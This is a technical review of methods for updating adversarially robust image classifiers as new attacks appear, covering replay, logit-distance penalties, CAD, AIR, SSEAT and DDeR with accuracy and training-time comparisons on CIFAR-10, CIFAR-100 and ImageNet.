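Fine-tuning a deployed robust model to a new attack can preserve its old defences to a fair extent if the defender still has the training data and can run every known attack. A vendor that updates its model on a server is usually in that position, so it can keep training against the old attacks while it adds the new one. In the most detailed experiment, on CIFAR-10, a model that went through three such updates ended with 34.92% union accuracy over four attacks. A model that trained on only the newest attack each time ended with 2.49%, and full retraining reached 37.44%. Full retraining had a clearer lead on two other datasets.

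### Three passes instead of eighty

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, briefly fine-tuned networks that resisted one kind of distance-limited attack to make them resist three. Before fine-tuning, their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 48.1% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, which it had trained against, but only 7.7% under $\ell_1$ changes of up to 12. Three more passes over the training data raised its $\ell_1$ accuracy to 48.7% and its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under all of the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, from 7.7% to 42.2%. But $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell to 44.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.7% to 82.7%. The tests used a strong form of PGD with access to the weights.

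Training from scratch for 80 passes did little better, reaching 42.4% with the same method and 44.0% with the worst-case objective, which runs every attack on every image and trains on whichever raises the loss most. On a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU, fine-tuning took 160 seconds per pass, or 8 minutes in total. The worst-case objective took 466 seconds per pass, or more than 10 hours for 80 passes.

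The short fine-tuning needs a robust model to start from. When Croce and Hein applied it to an ordinarily trained network, both clean accuracy and union accuracy were significantly lower. It is also quick only by the standards of adversarial training, since a single pass over ImageNet's more than one million photographs took 13.5 hours. That pass raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 0% to 21.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%.

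Part of the saving comes from training each batch on either an $\ell_1$ or an $\ell_\infty$ attack and never running the $\ell_2$ attack. If a linear classifier withstands two alterations of an image, it also withstands any weighted average of them, because its score on the average is the average of its scores. With the limits used on CIFAR-10, the averages of permitted $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes include every $\ell_2$ change up to about 0.62, which is more than the target of 0.5. A neural network isn't linear, but the ResNet-18's accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks still rose from 59.8% to 68.1%. This shortcut doesn't extend to warping or colour shifts, which these distance limits don't describe.

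To choose the attack for a batch, Croce and Hein keep a running average of each attack's success rate, $e_1$ and $e_\infty$, and pick attack $p$ with probability

$$\Pr(p)=\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty}.$$

If $\ell_1$ attacks currently break 60% of training images and $\ell_\infty$ attacks break 40%, 60% of batches will use the $\ell_1$ attack. Choosing between the two with equal probability gave almost the same results, so the exact weighting probably matters less than continuing to train on the old attack.

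Dropping the old attack from training is much more damaging. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned a very large $\ell_\infty$-robust network against $\ell_1$ attacks alone. After three passes, its $\ell_1$ accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, the product of a long training run, fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Training the same network on both attacks left its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy at about 54%.

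### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues extended this approach beyond distance limits to attacks that arrive one after another. Their method, regularised continual robust training, starts with ordinary adversarial training and fine-tunes the model whenever a new attack appears. Both stages include a penalty derived from a theorem about logits, the scores (one per class) that a classifier converts to probabilities.

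For an image $x$, let $d_1(x)$ be the furthest that one attack can move the logits from their clean values, measured as a straight-line distance, and let $d_2(x)$ be the same for a second attack. $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the average losses under the two attacks, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger. Then, with high probability over a sample of $n$ images,

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

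$M_1$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the logits. The proof compares two attacked versions of an image with the clean image. The distance between the attacked versions' logits is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits, so their losses differ by at most $M_1$ times that sum.

The term $D = M_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/2n}$ accounts for sampling error, where $M_2$ is the largest possible loss and $\rho$ is the probability that the bound fails. For 10,000 held-out images, a maximum loss of 1 and a failure probability of 5%, $D$ is about 0.014, so the bound depends almost entirely on the logit distances.

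An invented example with three classes shows how loose the bound can be. A clean image has logits (5, 2, 0), and the first class is correct. At worst, an $\ell_2$ attack moves the logits to (4, 3, 0), a distance of 1.41, and a warping attack moves them to (2, 4, 1), a distance of 3.74. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, $M_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound allows the two losses to differ by up to 7.29. The actual losses are 0.33 and 2.17, a difference of 1.84.

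A corollary puts the same limit on the gap between the union loss and the clean loss. If a model has a low clean loss and no attack can move its logits far, its union loss has to be low as well. Dai and colleagues therefore add the logit distance to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathcal{L}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d(x_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training images, $d(x_i)$ is the furthest that the attack chosen for the current batch can move the logits of image $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $d(x_i)$ requires an extra attack, which uses only one step to save time. The main adversarial training still uses ten steps.

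The theorem does not guarantee against forgetting, because it compares two attacks on one model, whereas forgetting is a difference between the models before and after an update. Dai and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The theorem also needs a loss that has a maximum and changes smoothly, which excludes cross-entropy, which has no fixed maximum, and the count of errors, which jumps from 0 to 1. A small gap is also not always desirable, since a model that gives every image the same logits has no gap but is useless.

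Measurements during training do support the idea behind the penalty. Over 25 passes of fine-tuning an $\ell_2$-robust model against StAdv, the warping attack, the gap between union and clean loss rose and fell with the logit distances, and the penalty kept both the gap and the distances lower. The clean loss fell with or without the penalty, but the union loss rose without it and fell with it.

### Which attack each batch trains on

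Dai and colleagues compare three ways to choose which attack to train on during an update. The simplest uses only the newest attack. The worst-case strategy runs every known attack on every image and trains on the most damaging result. Replay picks one known attack for each batch, choosing the attacks that currently do the most harm more often. It generalises Croce and Hein's sampling rule to any set of attacks.

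To replay an old attack, the defender keeps the clean images and the attack code and generates new adversarial examples against the current weights, so the old examples don't need to be stored. This makes forgetting easier to deal with than in most continual learning, where the old data may be gone.

The time each replay update takes also stays roughly constant as the list of attacks grows. The three replay updates in the CIFAR-10 experiment took 2.40, 2.27 and 2.34 hours. With the worst-case strategy, they took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours, because each update ran more attacks on every image than the last.

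*Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) uses replay with consistency regularisation. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* argues that replay and limits on weight changes both still allow forgetting, so it combines specialised defence modules for each input. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods often assume plenty of adversarial examples for each new attack.

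### Four attacks in sequence

The main experiment used WideResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The model first trained against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, then had a ten-pass update after each new attack: StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, and ReColor. These attacks were new to the model, but StAdv dates from 2018 and ReColor from 2019. In the tests, the attacker had the model's weights and used AutoAttack for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 20-step attacks for StAdv and ReColor.

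The table gives union accuracy over the attacks known at each stage. In the rows with a penalty, initial training used it too.

| Update strategy | After StAdv | After $\ell_\infty$ | After ReColor | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 90.41% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 90.45% |
| Replay | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 86.64% |
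| Replay, with penalty | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 87.62% |
| Worst case | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 83.64% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut $\ell_2$ accuracy from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the penalty, it fell from 69.84% to 62.22%. The next update, on $\ell_\infty$ alone, restored $\ell_2$ accuracy to 70.53% but cut StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.17%. With the penalty, StAdv accuracy fell to 47.33%. The two distance-limited attacks, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, are similar enough that training on one helps with the other, while StAdv, which warps the image, is quite different.

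After the last update, the newest-attack-only model had 90.41% clean accuracy and 69.03% accuracy under ReColor, close to the best result for that attack. A vendor that checked only those two figures would think the update had succeeded and miss that StAdv accuracy had fallen to 3.93%. Adding the penalty to newest-attack-only training reduced this loss but didn't prevent it, and StAdv accuracy ended at 19.20%. Replay made a larger difference to the final figures than the penalty did.

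Much of the penalty's benefit came before any update. The initial model with the penalty, which had trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks, already had 31.27% union accuracy over all four attacks. Without the penalty, the figure was 1.24%. Three updates with replay and the penalty therefore added less than four points to the four-attack figure, and they didn't add them steadily:

| Model with replay and penalty | $\ell_\infty$ accuracy | ReColor accuracy | Union over all four attacks |
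|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% |
| After StAdv update | 15.36% | 63.31% | 15.29% |
| After $\ell_\infty$ update | 36.59% | 72.16% | 35.52% |
| After ReColor update | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

The StAdv update halved the union figure because the model lost resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks that it had gained as a side effect of $\ell_2$ training. The definition of continual adaptive robustness does not count this loss, since $\ell_\infty$ was not yet a known attack. The ReColor update achieved almost nothing because the model already withstood ReColor about as well as it ever would. Testing the deployed model against ReColor before updating it could have saved 3.35 hours.

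Totals can also hide robustness negative flips, the newly broken images that Angioni and colleagues count.

### A fair comparison of training time

A vendor whose deployed model already has the penalty and the earlier updates only needs to run the last update, which took 3.35 hours. Training from scratch on all four attacks took 13.15 hours with a randomly chosen attack for each batch, and gave 30.76% union accuracy. The worst-case objective took 61.09 hours and gave 37.44%. The update was about four times faster than random-attack training, with better robustness, and 18 times faster than worst-case training, with slightly worse robustness.

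The advantage shrinks for a vendor that has no model yet and already knows all four attacks, and so has no reason to train on them one by one. The whole incremental sequence took 26.86 hours, including 17.17 for initial training. That is less than half the time of worst-case retraining but twice that of random sampling.

A product that stays in service as new attacks appear needs repeated updates, so total training time matters. The three updates with replay and the penalty took 9.69 hours in total. Retraining from scratch after each new attack was discovered would have taken about 34 hours with random sampling and 158 hours with the worst-case objective.

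The penalty saves less time than these comparisons suggest, because it slows initial training. Ordinary initial training took 8.68 hours, or 26.75 hours with the three worst-case updates included, which is almost the same total as for replay with the penalty. The worst-case sequence also ended with slightly higher union accuracy (36.02% compared with 34.92%), though its clean accuracy was four points lower. The penalty mainly moves training time from the updates to the initial training, which suits a vendor that needs to release a patch quickly.

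All these times are approximate. Dai and colleagues count retraining time only up to the best pass but count all ten passes of an update, which favours retraining. They also report 17.17 hours for the initial training in their main results but 11.15 hours in an appendix. Using the shorter figure would reduce the incremental total to about 21 hours.

Longer updates can close some of the remaining gap in robustness. Replay with the penalty reached 36.83% robustness with 25 passes per update instead of ten, and the last update took 7.78 hours. Applying the penalty to the features before the final layer, rather than to the logits, reached 37.15% with ten passes, but clean accuracy fell to 83.94%.

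### Attacks the model never trained against

A model remains exposed between the discovery of an attack and the release of an update, so its resistance to unfamiliar attacks matters too. Dai and colleagues tested several penalties in initial training on CIFAR-10. They trained each model against $\ell_2$ attacks only, then tested it against twelve attacks, including artificial snow, JPEG artefacts and kaleidoscope patterns. Among these penalties, the noise penalties avoid an extra attack step because they limit how far random changes move the logits.

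| Penalty in initial training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_2$ accuracy | Average over twelve attacks | Union over twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| Attack-based | 89.57% | 70.29% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| Uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
| Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 68.19% | 49.33% | 4.18% |

Every penalty raised the average by four to five points. The union figures are still very low, and an attacker who could choose among the twelve attacks would succeed on about 94% of images. The strength of the penalty seems to matter a lot. Accuracy under the unseen StAdv attack was 17.44% in this test, which used $\lambda=0.5$, and 48.23% for the initial model in the four-attack sequence, which used $\lambda=1$.

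Training against several attacks also helps with unfamiliar ones. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks, trained from scratch, against eight attacks outside their three distance limits, such as patches, fog and elastic distortion. Their method reached 15.9% union accuracy, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on a single distance limit.

### Random noise helps at the start and hurts later

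The noise penalties often do harm in fine-tuning, although they look attractive for small devices because they use few resources. Dai and colleagues tested 144 pairs of initial and new attacks on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They trained each initial model without a penalty, then updated it using replay, with and without the penalty. In some pairs, the new attack was a stronger version of the initial one.

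The uniform-noise penalty lowered union accuracy for many of the pairs, and the Gaussian-noise penalty generally lowered it too. The attack-based penalty usually raised union accuracy, by as much as 8.66 points when a StAdv-robust model had to learn to resist kaleidoscope patterns, but it tended to reduce clean accuracy. The noise penalties likely did worse because they reduce robustness to the attacks used in training, as the $\ell_2$ column above shows, and those are the attacks the model needs to resist during an update.

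These tests are the most relevant to a deployed model that was trained without any penalty. They suggest that adding the attack-based penalty at the first update can still help, although they cover only one new attack at a time.

### Where training from scratch wins

Dai and colleagues repeated the sequence on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and also in a different order ($\ell_\infty$, StAdv, ReColor, then $\ell_2$). The table gives union accuracy over all four attacks at the end of each sequence, with ten passes per update. The "no updates" column is for the initial model with the penalty.

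| Dataset and first attack | No updates | Replay | Replay, with penalty | Worst-case updates | From scratch, random | From scratch, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 31.27% | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 30.76% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 29.87% | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 30.76% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, $\ell_2$ | 18.01% | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 45.71% | 55.31% |
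| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.92% | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 45.71% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 4.37% | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 14.57% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 8.62% | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 13.60% | 19.15% |

Worst-case training from scratch performs best on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, whichever attack comes first. On ImageNette with $\ell_2$ first, it leads replay with the penalty by almost 13 points. On CIFAR-10, however, worst-case updates to an $\ell_\infty$-robust model beat training from scratch by four points.

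The attack a model is first trained against matters as much as the update method. Starting with $\ell_\infty$ gave better final results on all three datasets, for every update strategy in the table. On ImageNette, the initial $\ell_\infty$ model with the penalty was already so robust that three updates lowered its union accuracy by a point. Vendors can choose this first attack before release, although they can't control which attacks researchers publish later.

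The penalty is less dependable than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. Adding it to replay gains more than five points in two of the six rows and about one point in another two. On CIFAR-100, it makes no real difference when $\ell_\infty$ comes first and lowers the result by 2.5 points when $\ell_2$ does. Two CIFAR-100 runs of random training from scratch against the same four attacks differ by about a point, so differences of that size may be noise.

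Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't beat the alternatives in every case and that it is unclear when retraining is better. They suggest that a network may need more capacity as the list of attacks grows, perhaps through adapters added during fine-tuning. Adapters would be convenient for small updates, but Dai and colleagues did not test them.

### From GPU hours to a small device

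Croce and Hein report using a V100, so their experiments give the clearest basis for an estimate. A V100 can perform roughly 15 trillion single-precision operations per second, about 12 times the rated speed of a Jetson TX2. If the TX2 ran at the same fraction of its rated speed and had enough memory, the 8-minute update of a ResNet-18 would take about an hour and a half. On a board rated at 0.1 trillion operations per second, it would take 20 hours.

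Dai and colleagues describe their training setup but don't say which processor they used. If it was about as fast as a V100, the last 3.35-hour update would take about 39 hours on the Jetson and three weeks on the slower board. Only the Jetson would finish within the seven-day grace period that the camera maker had in the earlier example.

On many devices, memory would be a tighter limit than speed. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million weights, so the weights, gradients and momentum take more than 400 MB, not counting activations. The device would also need the labelled training images for replay. For a fleet of cameras, it is far more practical to run the update once on a server and send out the new weights, which take up about 146 MB at 32 bits each or 37 MB at 8 bits.

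## What if the defender has only a few examples and cannot keep old ones?

Replaying old attacks, as regularised continual robust training does, requires the training images and working code for every known attack. A vendor that learns of an attack from customer complaints may have neither. It may receive a few dozen altered photographs without being told how they were made, and privacy law or limited storage may prevent it from keeping them.

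Four methods avoid keeping all the old data by storing things such as average feature vectors or a copy of the previous model. Their reported accuracies under attack range from about 20% to 95%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the attacker knew in each experiment. Only one of the four was clearly tested against an attacker who has the model's weights, and its accuracies are among the lowest. That is the realistic attacker to assume for a device that people can buy and take apart.

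### A second model for attacked images

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) leaves the deployed model unchanged and adds a second network, the defence model, to handle attacked images. For each new attack, the system (CAD) receives $K$ altered images per class with correct labels. The paper uses $K=10$, so an update on CIFAR-10 has 100 images. In a real deployment, the images would come from web crawlers, a security team and users.

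The defence model has the same architecture as the original. It first trains for 100 passes on PGD-altered copies of the training images. From then on, only the last layer, the classifier, changes. The other layers stay frozen and form the feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers.

Each new attack gets its own set of output classes. With $N$ real classes, an image of class $y$ altered by attack number $i$ gets the label

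$$y^{i}=y+N\times i.$$

CIFAR-10 has $N=10$ classes, numbered from 0, and cats are class 3. An image of a cat altered by the initial attack keeps the label 3, one altered by the first new attack gets 13, and one altered by the second gets 23. The system divides the predicted label by 10 and keeps the remainder as its answer, so 3, 13 and 23 all mean "cat". If the model confuses two attacks but gets the class right, the answer is still correct. If it predicts 25 instead of 23, the answer is wrong, because the remainder is 5, which means "dog".

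Before each update, CAD discards the new images that the defence model already classifies correctly. It then trains the enlarged classifier for four passes.

Ten images per class are easy to overfit, so the initial training reserves space for later attacks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier starts with 80 spare outputs, ten for each of eight expected attacks. The training blends the internal features of images from different classes and assigns the blends to spare outputs. This pushes the real classes into tighter groups with gaps between them. When a new attack arrives, its outputs start from the spare weights. The defender therefore has to guess in advance how many attacks will come.

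The classifier could also start assigning images altered by old attacks to the new outputs. To prevent this, CAD stores a prototype, the average of the extractor's outputs for the available images, for each class and attack. Later updates train the classifier on these prototypes as well as on the new images. Because the extractor never changes, the prototypes don't go out of date.

Keeping prototypes instead of images saves more storage when the images are larger. After eight CIFAR-10 updates, the 90 prototypes take about 230 KB, while the 800 new images would take 2.5 MB. Both are small compared with the 146 MB defence model. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes, about 7 MB of prototypes replaces 1.2 GB of uncompressed images.

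The last part is a small four-layer network that estimates how much to trust each model on a given image. Suppose the original model scores an attacked image of a cat 1 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", while the defence model scores it 5 and 2. If the network gives the models weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the combined scores are 4.6 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", so the image is correctly classified. For a clean photograph, the weights should favour the original model.

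Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in a CIFAR-10 test with four attacks. At the end of the test, the full system's accuracy averaged 85.3% over the attacks. Without the prototypes it averaged 78.5%, and without the reserved space 71.8%. Removing the estimator left the average unchanged but cut clean accuracy from 95.8% to 55.9%.

### Ten examples per class, stage by stage

The two main experiments measure accuracy differently. The ImageNet-100 columns below give accuracy on each attack right after the defence was updated for it, so they don't show forgetting. The CIFAR-10 columns give average accuracy over all attacks so far. "No limits" is a version with plenty of examples and a separate defence model for each attack.

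| Update | ImageNet-100 attack | 10 per class | No limits | CIFAR-10 attack | 10 per class | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PGD | 83.7% | 83.7% | PGD | 94.5% | – |
| 1 | SNIM | 83.4% | 83.9% | SNIM | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| 2 | BIM | 82.0% | 84.0% | VNIM | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| 3 | RFGSM | 82.5% | 82.6% | CW | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | MIM | 83.5% | 84.3% | DeepFool | 84.8% | 94.9% |
| 5 | DIM | 82.0% | 83.8% | EAD | 81.1% | 95.3% |
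| 6 | NIM | 81.9% | 84.2% | EADEN | 82.1% | 94.6% |
| 7 | VNIM | 82.2% | 82.2% | OnePixel | 82.8% | 96.0% |
| 8 | VMIM | 81.9% | 82.0% | SparseFool | 78.2% | 95.2% |

On ImageNet-100, ten examples per class work almost as well as an unlimited supply, and clean accuracy is 88.1%, versus 89.8% for the undefended model. But all nine attacks use the gradient under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. They therefore search the same set $\mathcal{S}$ in the min-max formula, and the updates never have to cover a new kind of alteration.

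The CIFAR-10 sequence is harder because it moves from $\ell_\infty$ attacks to $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks and finally to attacks that change only a few pixels. CAD ends 17 points behind the unlimited version but still does better than the methods that Wang and colleagues borrowed from ordinary continual learning, the best of which ended at 75.3%.

Average accuracy can hide a poor result on one attack. The average was 82.8% over eight attacks and 78.2% over nine, so the last update raised the sum of the per-attack accuracies only from 6.624 to 7.038, or by about 0.41. Either the final model withstands SparseFool on about 41% of images, or it does better than that and lost the difference on earlier attacks. Union accuracy is at most about 41% in the first case and could be anywhere up to 78.2% in the second, but the averages don't show which case applies.

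### Attacks aimed at the wrong model

CAD's 94.5% accuracy under PGD is much higher than the roughly 50% that the best CIFAR-10 models in Pan and Yao's benchmark kept under AutoAttack. The difference arises because CAD assumes the attacker knows the original model's architecture and training data but is unaware of the defence. The experiments therefore generate every attack against the original model, which never changes, and then test the whole system on the resulting images.

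The defence model also learns from images that fool a different network, whereas adversarial training usually keeps generating attacks against the current model. An update can succeed by learning the traces that a particular attack leaves when it targets the original model.

The results without the estimator suggest that this happens. The defence model averaged 85.3% accuracy on attacked images but 55.9% on clean ones. Accuracy against an attacker who can adapt could not be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker could leave the images unchanged and the model would be right 55.9% of the time.

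An attacker who has all three networks could run PGD through the combined system, since all three have gradients. Fooling the estimator alone might be enough. In the earlier example, changing the weights from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1 turns the scores into 1.4 for "cat" and 5.6 for "dog". The original model then determines the answer, and without a defence it gets almost nothing right under these attacks.

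Wang and colleagues place CAD in the cloud, where the weights are easier to hide, which makes their assumption more plausible. But a cloud service still answers queries, so an attacker who searches by trial and error would be testing inputs against the whole system, including the defence, even without knowing the defence is there.

### Does performance level off?

Wang and colleagues claim that CAD eventually needs no more updates. On CIFAR-10, they trained it on a growing list of attacks and measured its accuracy on four unseen attacks (DIM, NIM, VNIM and VMIM). Adapting to four real attacks raised the average accuracy from 71.9% to 77.0%. They then ran out of suitable real attacks, so they simulated more with perturbation forgery, a technique from their earlier work on detecting adversarial images. Average accuracy reached 80% after 10 simulated attacks, 86% after 20, and 89% after both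 30 and 40.

The curve flattens, but all four test attacks are $\ell_\infty$ attacks related to the PGD attack that CAD learned first, and they again target the unchanged original model. The result shows that more simulated noise eventually stops helping against this family of attacks, but it is no reason to expect 89% against warping or colour shifts. In the sequence of real attacks with different limits, the average was lowest after the last update, and Wang and colleagues call a growing range of attack types a significant challenge.

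They acknowledge that there are too few types of real attack to find the levelling-off point. They also argue from the levelling-off that a defender who reserves enough outputs will never run out. Forty updates on CIFAR-10 would need 400 spare outputs, which add little to the model. The harder problem is that a new kind of attack might not fit into the space that the initial training left.

### AIR: rehearsal without stored data

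*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) presents Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), which keeps no images or prototypes from earlier attacks. During an update, AIR uses pseudo-replay, training the new model to match a frozen copy of the previous model on stand-in images derived from the new attack's images.

To make the isotropic stand-ins, AIR adds random noise to an adversarial image, then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. This breaks up the new attack's pattern but leaves the subject recognisable. Training penalises the new model when its class probabilities for these images differ from the old model's. The reasoning is that old and new attacks both alter a photograph only slightly, so their images all lie close to the original, and two models that agree near the new attack's images should also roughly agree on those from the old attacks.

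AIR makes the anisotropic stand-ins by blending two images, with each contributing between 30% and 70%. The training target is the old model's output on the blended image. For a blend of 60% cat and 40% truck, that might be 55% cat, 25% truck and 20% everything else. Zhou and Hua found that training sometimes collapsed when the target was instead the old model's outputs for the two separate images, mixed in the same proportions.

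A third penalty asks the new model to give similar answers for an adversarial image and its noisy stand-in, so that different attacks on cats end up in the same group. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{AIR}=\mathcal{L}_{AT}+\lambda_{SD}(\mathcal{L}_{IR}+\mathcal{L}_{AR})+\lambda_{Reg}\mathcal{L}_{Reg},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{AT}$ is the ordinary adversarial training loss on the new attack, $\mathcal{L}_{IR}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{AR}$ are the two replay penalties, and $\mathcal{L}_{Reg}$ is the third penalty. The two $\lambda$ factors set their strength.

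The experiments use white-box attacks within $\ell_\infty$ limits. In one CIFAR-10 sequence, a WideResNet-34-10 trained first on PGD, then on the single-step attack FGSM, and finally on clean images. These are the accuracies at the end:

| Method | PGD | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 21.9% | 36.8% | 84.6% |
| Feature extraction | 44.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| AIR | 42.4% | 52.4% | 76.7% |
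| Joint training on all three | 44.4% | 51.4% | 70.6% |

AIR prevents most of the forgetting and, on PGD, comes within two points of joint training. Feature extraction, a simpler baseline whose name usually means freezing the old layers, also does this and scores slightly better than AIR on both attacks. However, the order of training matters, because when the sequence started with clean images and ended with PGD, feature extraction finished with 38.0% clean accuracy and AIR with 75.8%.

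FGSM and PGD again search the same set $\mathcal{S}$, so these sequences don't test a new kind of alteration either. Zhou and Hua come closest with a pair of PGD attacks that have different limits. A model trained on the stronger attack and then the weaker one kept 10.9% accuracy under the stronger attack with ordinary adversarial training and 29.1% with AIR. Joint training reached 36.6%. Even changing only the size of the limit left a larger gap than changing the attack method.

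### Low accuracy or a stronger attacker?

The two groups disagree about what makes a test realistic. Wang and colleagues write that AIR's "poor performance in both adversarial and clean data" hinders real deployment and casts doubt on its whole setting. Both groups also claim to be the first to study continual adversarial defence.

Zhou and Hua and CAD disagree partly about how to describe the problem. Zhou and Hua treat a cat under attack as still a cat, so in their view one shared set of outputs is enough, and the defender needs neither complex prior knowledge nor much memory. CAD treats a cat under a new attack as a new class. This makes it easy to add an attack without changing the features, but it depends on attacks leaving patterns that the frozen extractor can tell apart.

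The criticism of AIR's robust accuracy is mostly unfair. Joint training, which had all attacks available, reached only 44.4% under PGD in the same white-box test, so AIR's 42.4% is close to the best its setting allows. CAD's much higher figures come from tests in which the attacker never sees the defence.

The criticism of its clean accuracy is stronger, because a vendor would struggle to justify a drop from roughly 96% to 77% on ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues also make a more realistic assumption about data than AIR, which discards the old adversarial examples but needs a full labelled training set for each new attack. A defender with that set and the code for FGSM could regenerate the old examples at any time, so AIR's main advantage applies when the old attack's code is missing or the old images have to be deleted.

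CAD makes more plausible assumptions about the examples available to an edge device, while AIR makes more plausible assumptions about the attacker. Neither paper tests a defense that has only ten examples per class against an attacker who knows the updated weights.

### SSEAT: a thousand saved images

SSEAT, the 2024 method in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, allows more storage and keeps a buffer of 1,000 images. A ResNet-18 trains on clean images for 40 passes, then on one attack per stage for 20 passes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each attack has 1,000 adversarial images, 100 per class.

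To choose which images to keep, SSEAT makes several versions of each by changing its colours, slanting it or cutting out a patch. It counts how often the model gives the same answer. If the model labels eight of ten versions "cat", the image has an uncertainty of 0.2. SSEAT sorts the images by uncertainty and keeps them at regular intervals, such as every second image when there are 2,000 candidates for 1,000 places. The buffer therefore includes typical images and ones close to the boundary between classes. A further penalty keeps the new model's answers on the saved images close to the previous model's.

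After a sequence of five attacks, SSEAT had 74.1% to 78.4% accuracy on those attacks and 81.9% on clean images. Without the buffer and the penalty, the same pipeline's accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower on each attack and 60.5% on clean images. In a separate ablation with more attacks, the buffer helped more than the penalty.

All these attacks are black-box, and several results suggest that they are weak. Raising the pixel limit from 8/255 to 32/255 should reduce accuracy sharply, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 78.4% to 76.7%. Another test varied the amount of training data per stage, starting at 100, which probably means 100 images per class, since the results at that size resemble the main ones. With ten times as many, accuracy under FGSM rose from 72.5% to 92.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.8%. The model then did better on attacked images than on clean ones,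 which suggests that, like CAD's defence model, it had learned to recognise the attack's pattern.

### One router per attack

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* presents DDeR, which is meant to avoid forgetting by giving each attack its own path through the network. The base is a frozen CLIP model, which was already trained to match images with text, and the defence consists of small low-rank adapters called experts. All attacks share the experts, but each attack has its own router, a single layer that selects a few experts and sets their weights. For example, if a router scores three experts 2, 1 and −1 and keeps the best two, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

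The experts change when a new attack arrives. To limit the damage, DDeR saves the most active experts' old weights and averages them equally with the new ones.

Nobody tells the device which attack it is facing, so another component, the sentinel, has to choose the router. The sentinel learns a short text-like description of each attack and picks the one that best matches the image's features. It has to learn to tell the attacks apart without keeping old images, so DDeR stores the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance of the features for each past attack $k$ and draws artificial features from them:

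$$f_k=\mu_k+L_kz$$

Here $z$ is random noise and $L_k$ is a matrix that gives the noise the stored covariance. These statistics describe a group's spread as well as its centre, whereas a prototype holds only the centre.

On ImageNet-1K, DDeR learned five attacks in sequence and finished with 67.4% to 69.8% accuracy on the attacks and 70.3% on clean images. SSEAT, retrained with the same kind of network, had 56.8% to 59.4% on the attacks and 61.0% on clean images. The sentinel accounts for much of DDeR's result. With the experts alone, accuracy under PGD was 55.9%. Adding the sentinel raised it to 64.6%, and training the sentinel on artificial features as well raised it to 67.4%.

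These figures need an independent test. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (68.5%) than under PGD at the same limit (67.4%), although AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, which suggests that at least some test images were not made against the finished model. In a comparison of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, the union accuracy equals the $\ell_1$ accuracy to the last digit for all seven methods, so it may just be the lowest of the three figures. In a sequence of PGD attacks, DDeR kept only 27.7% accuracy under 20 steps with a limit of 16/255. Even if the figures are correct, an attacker with the weights could try to push the sentinel towards the wrong router, much as with CAD's estimator.

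### What could fit on a device

| Method | Kept for old attacks | Added to the deployed model | Attacker in the tests | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
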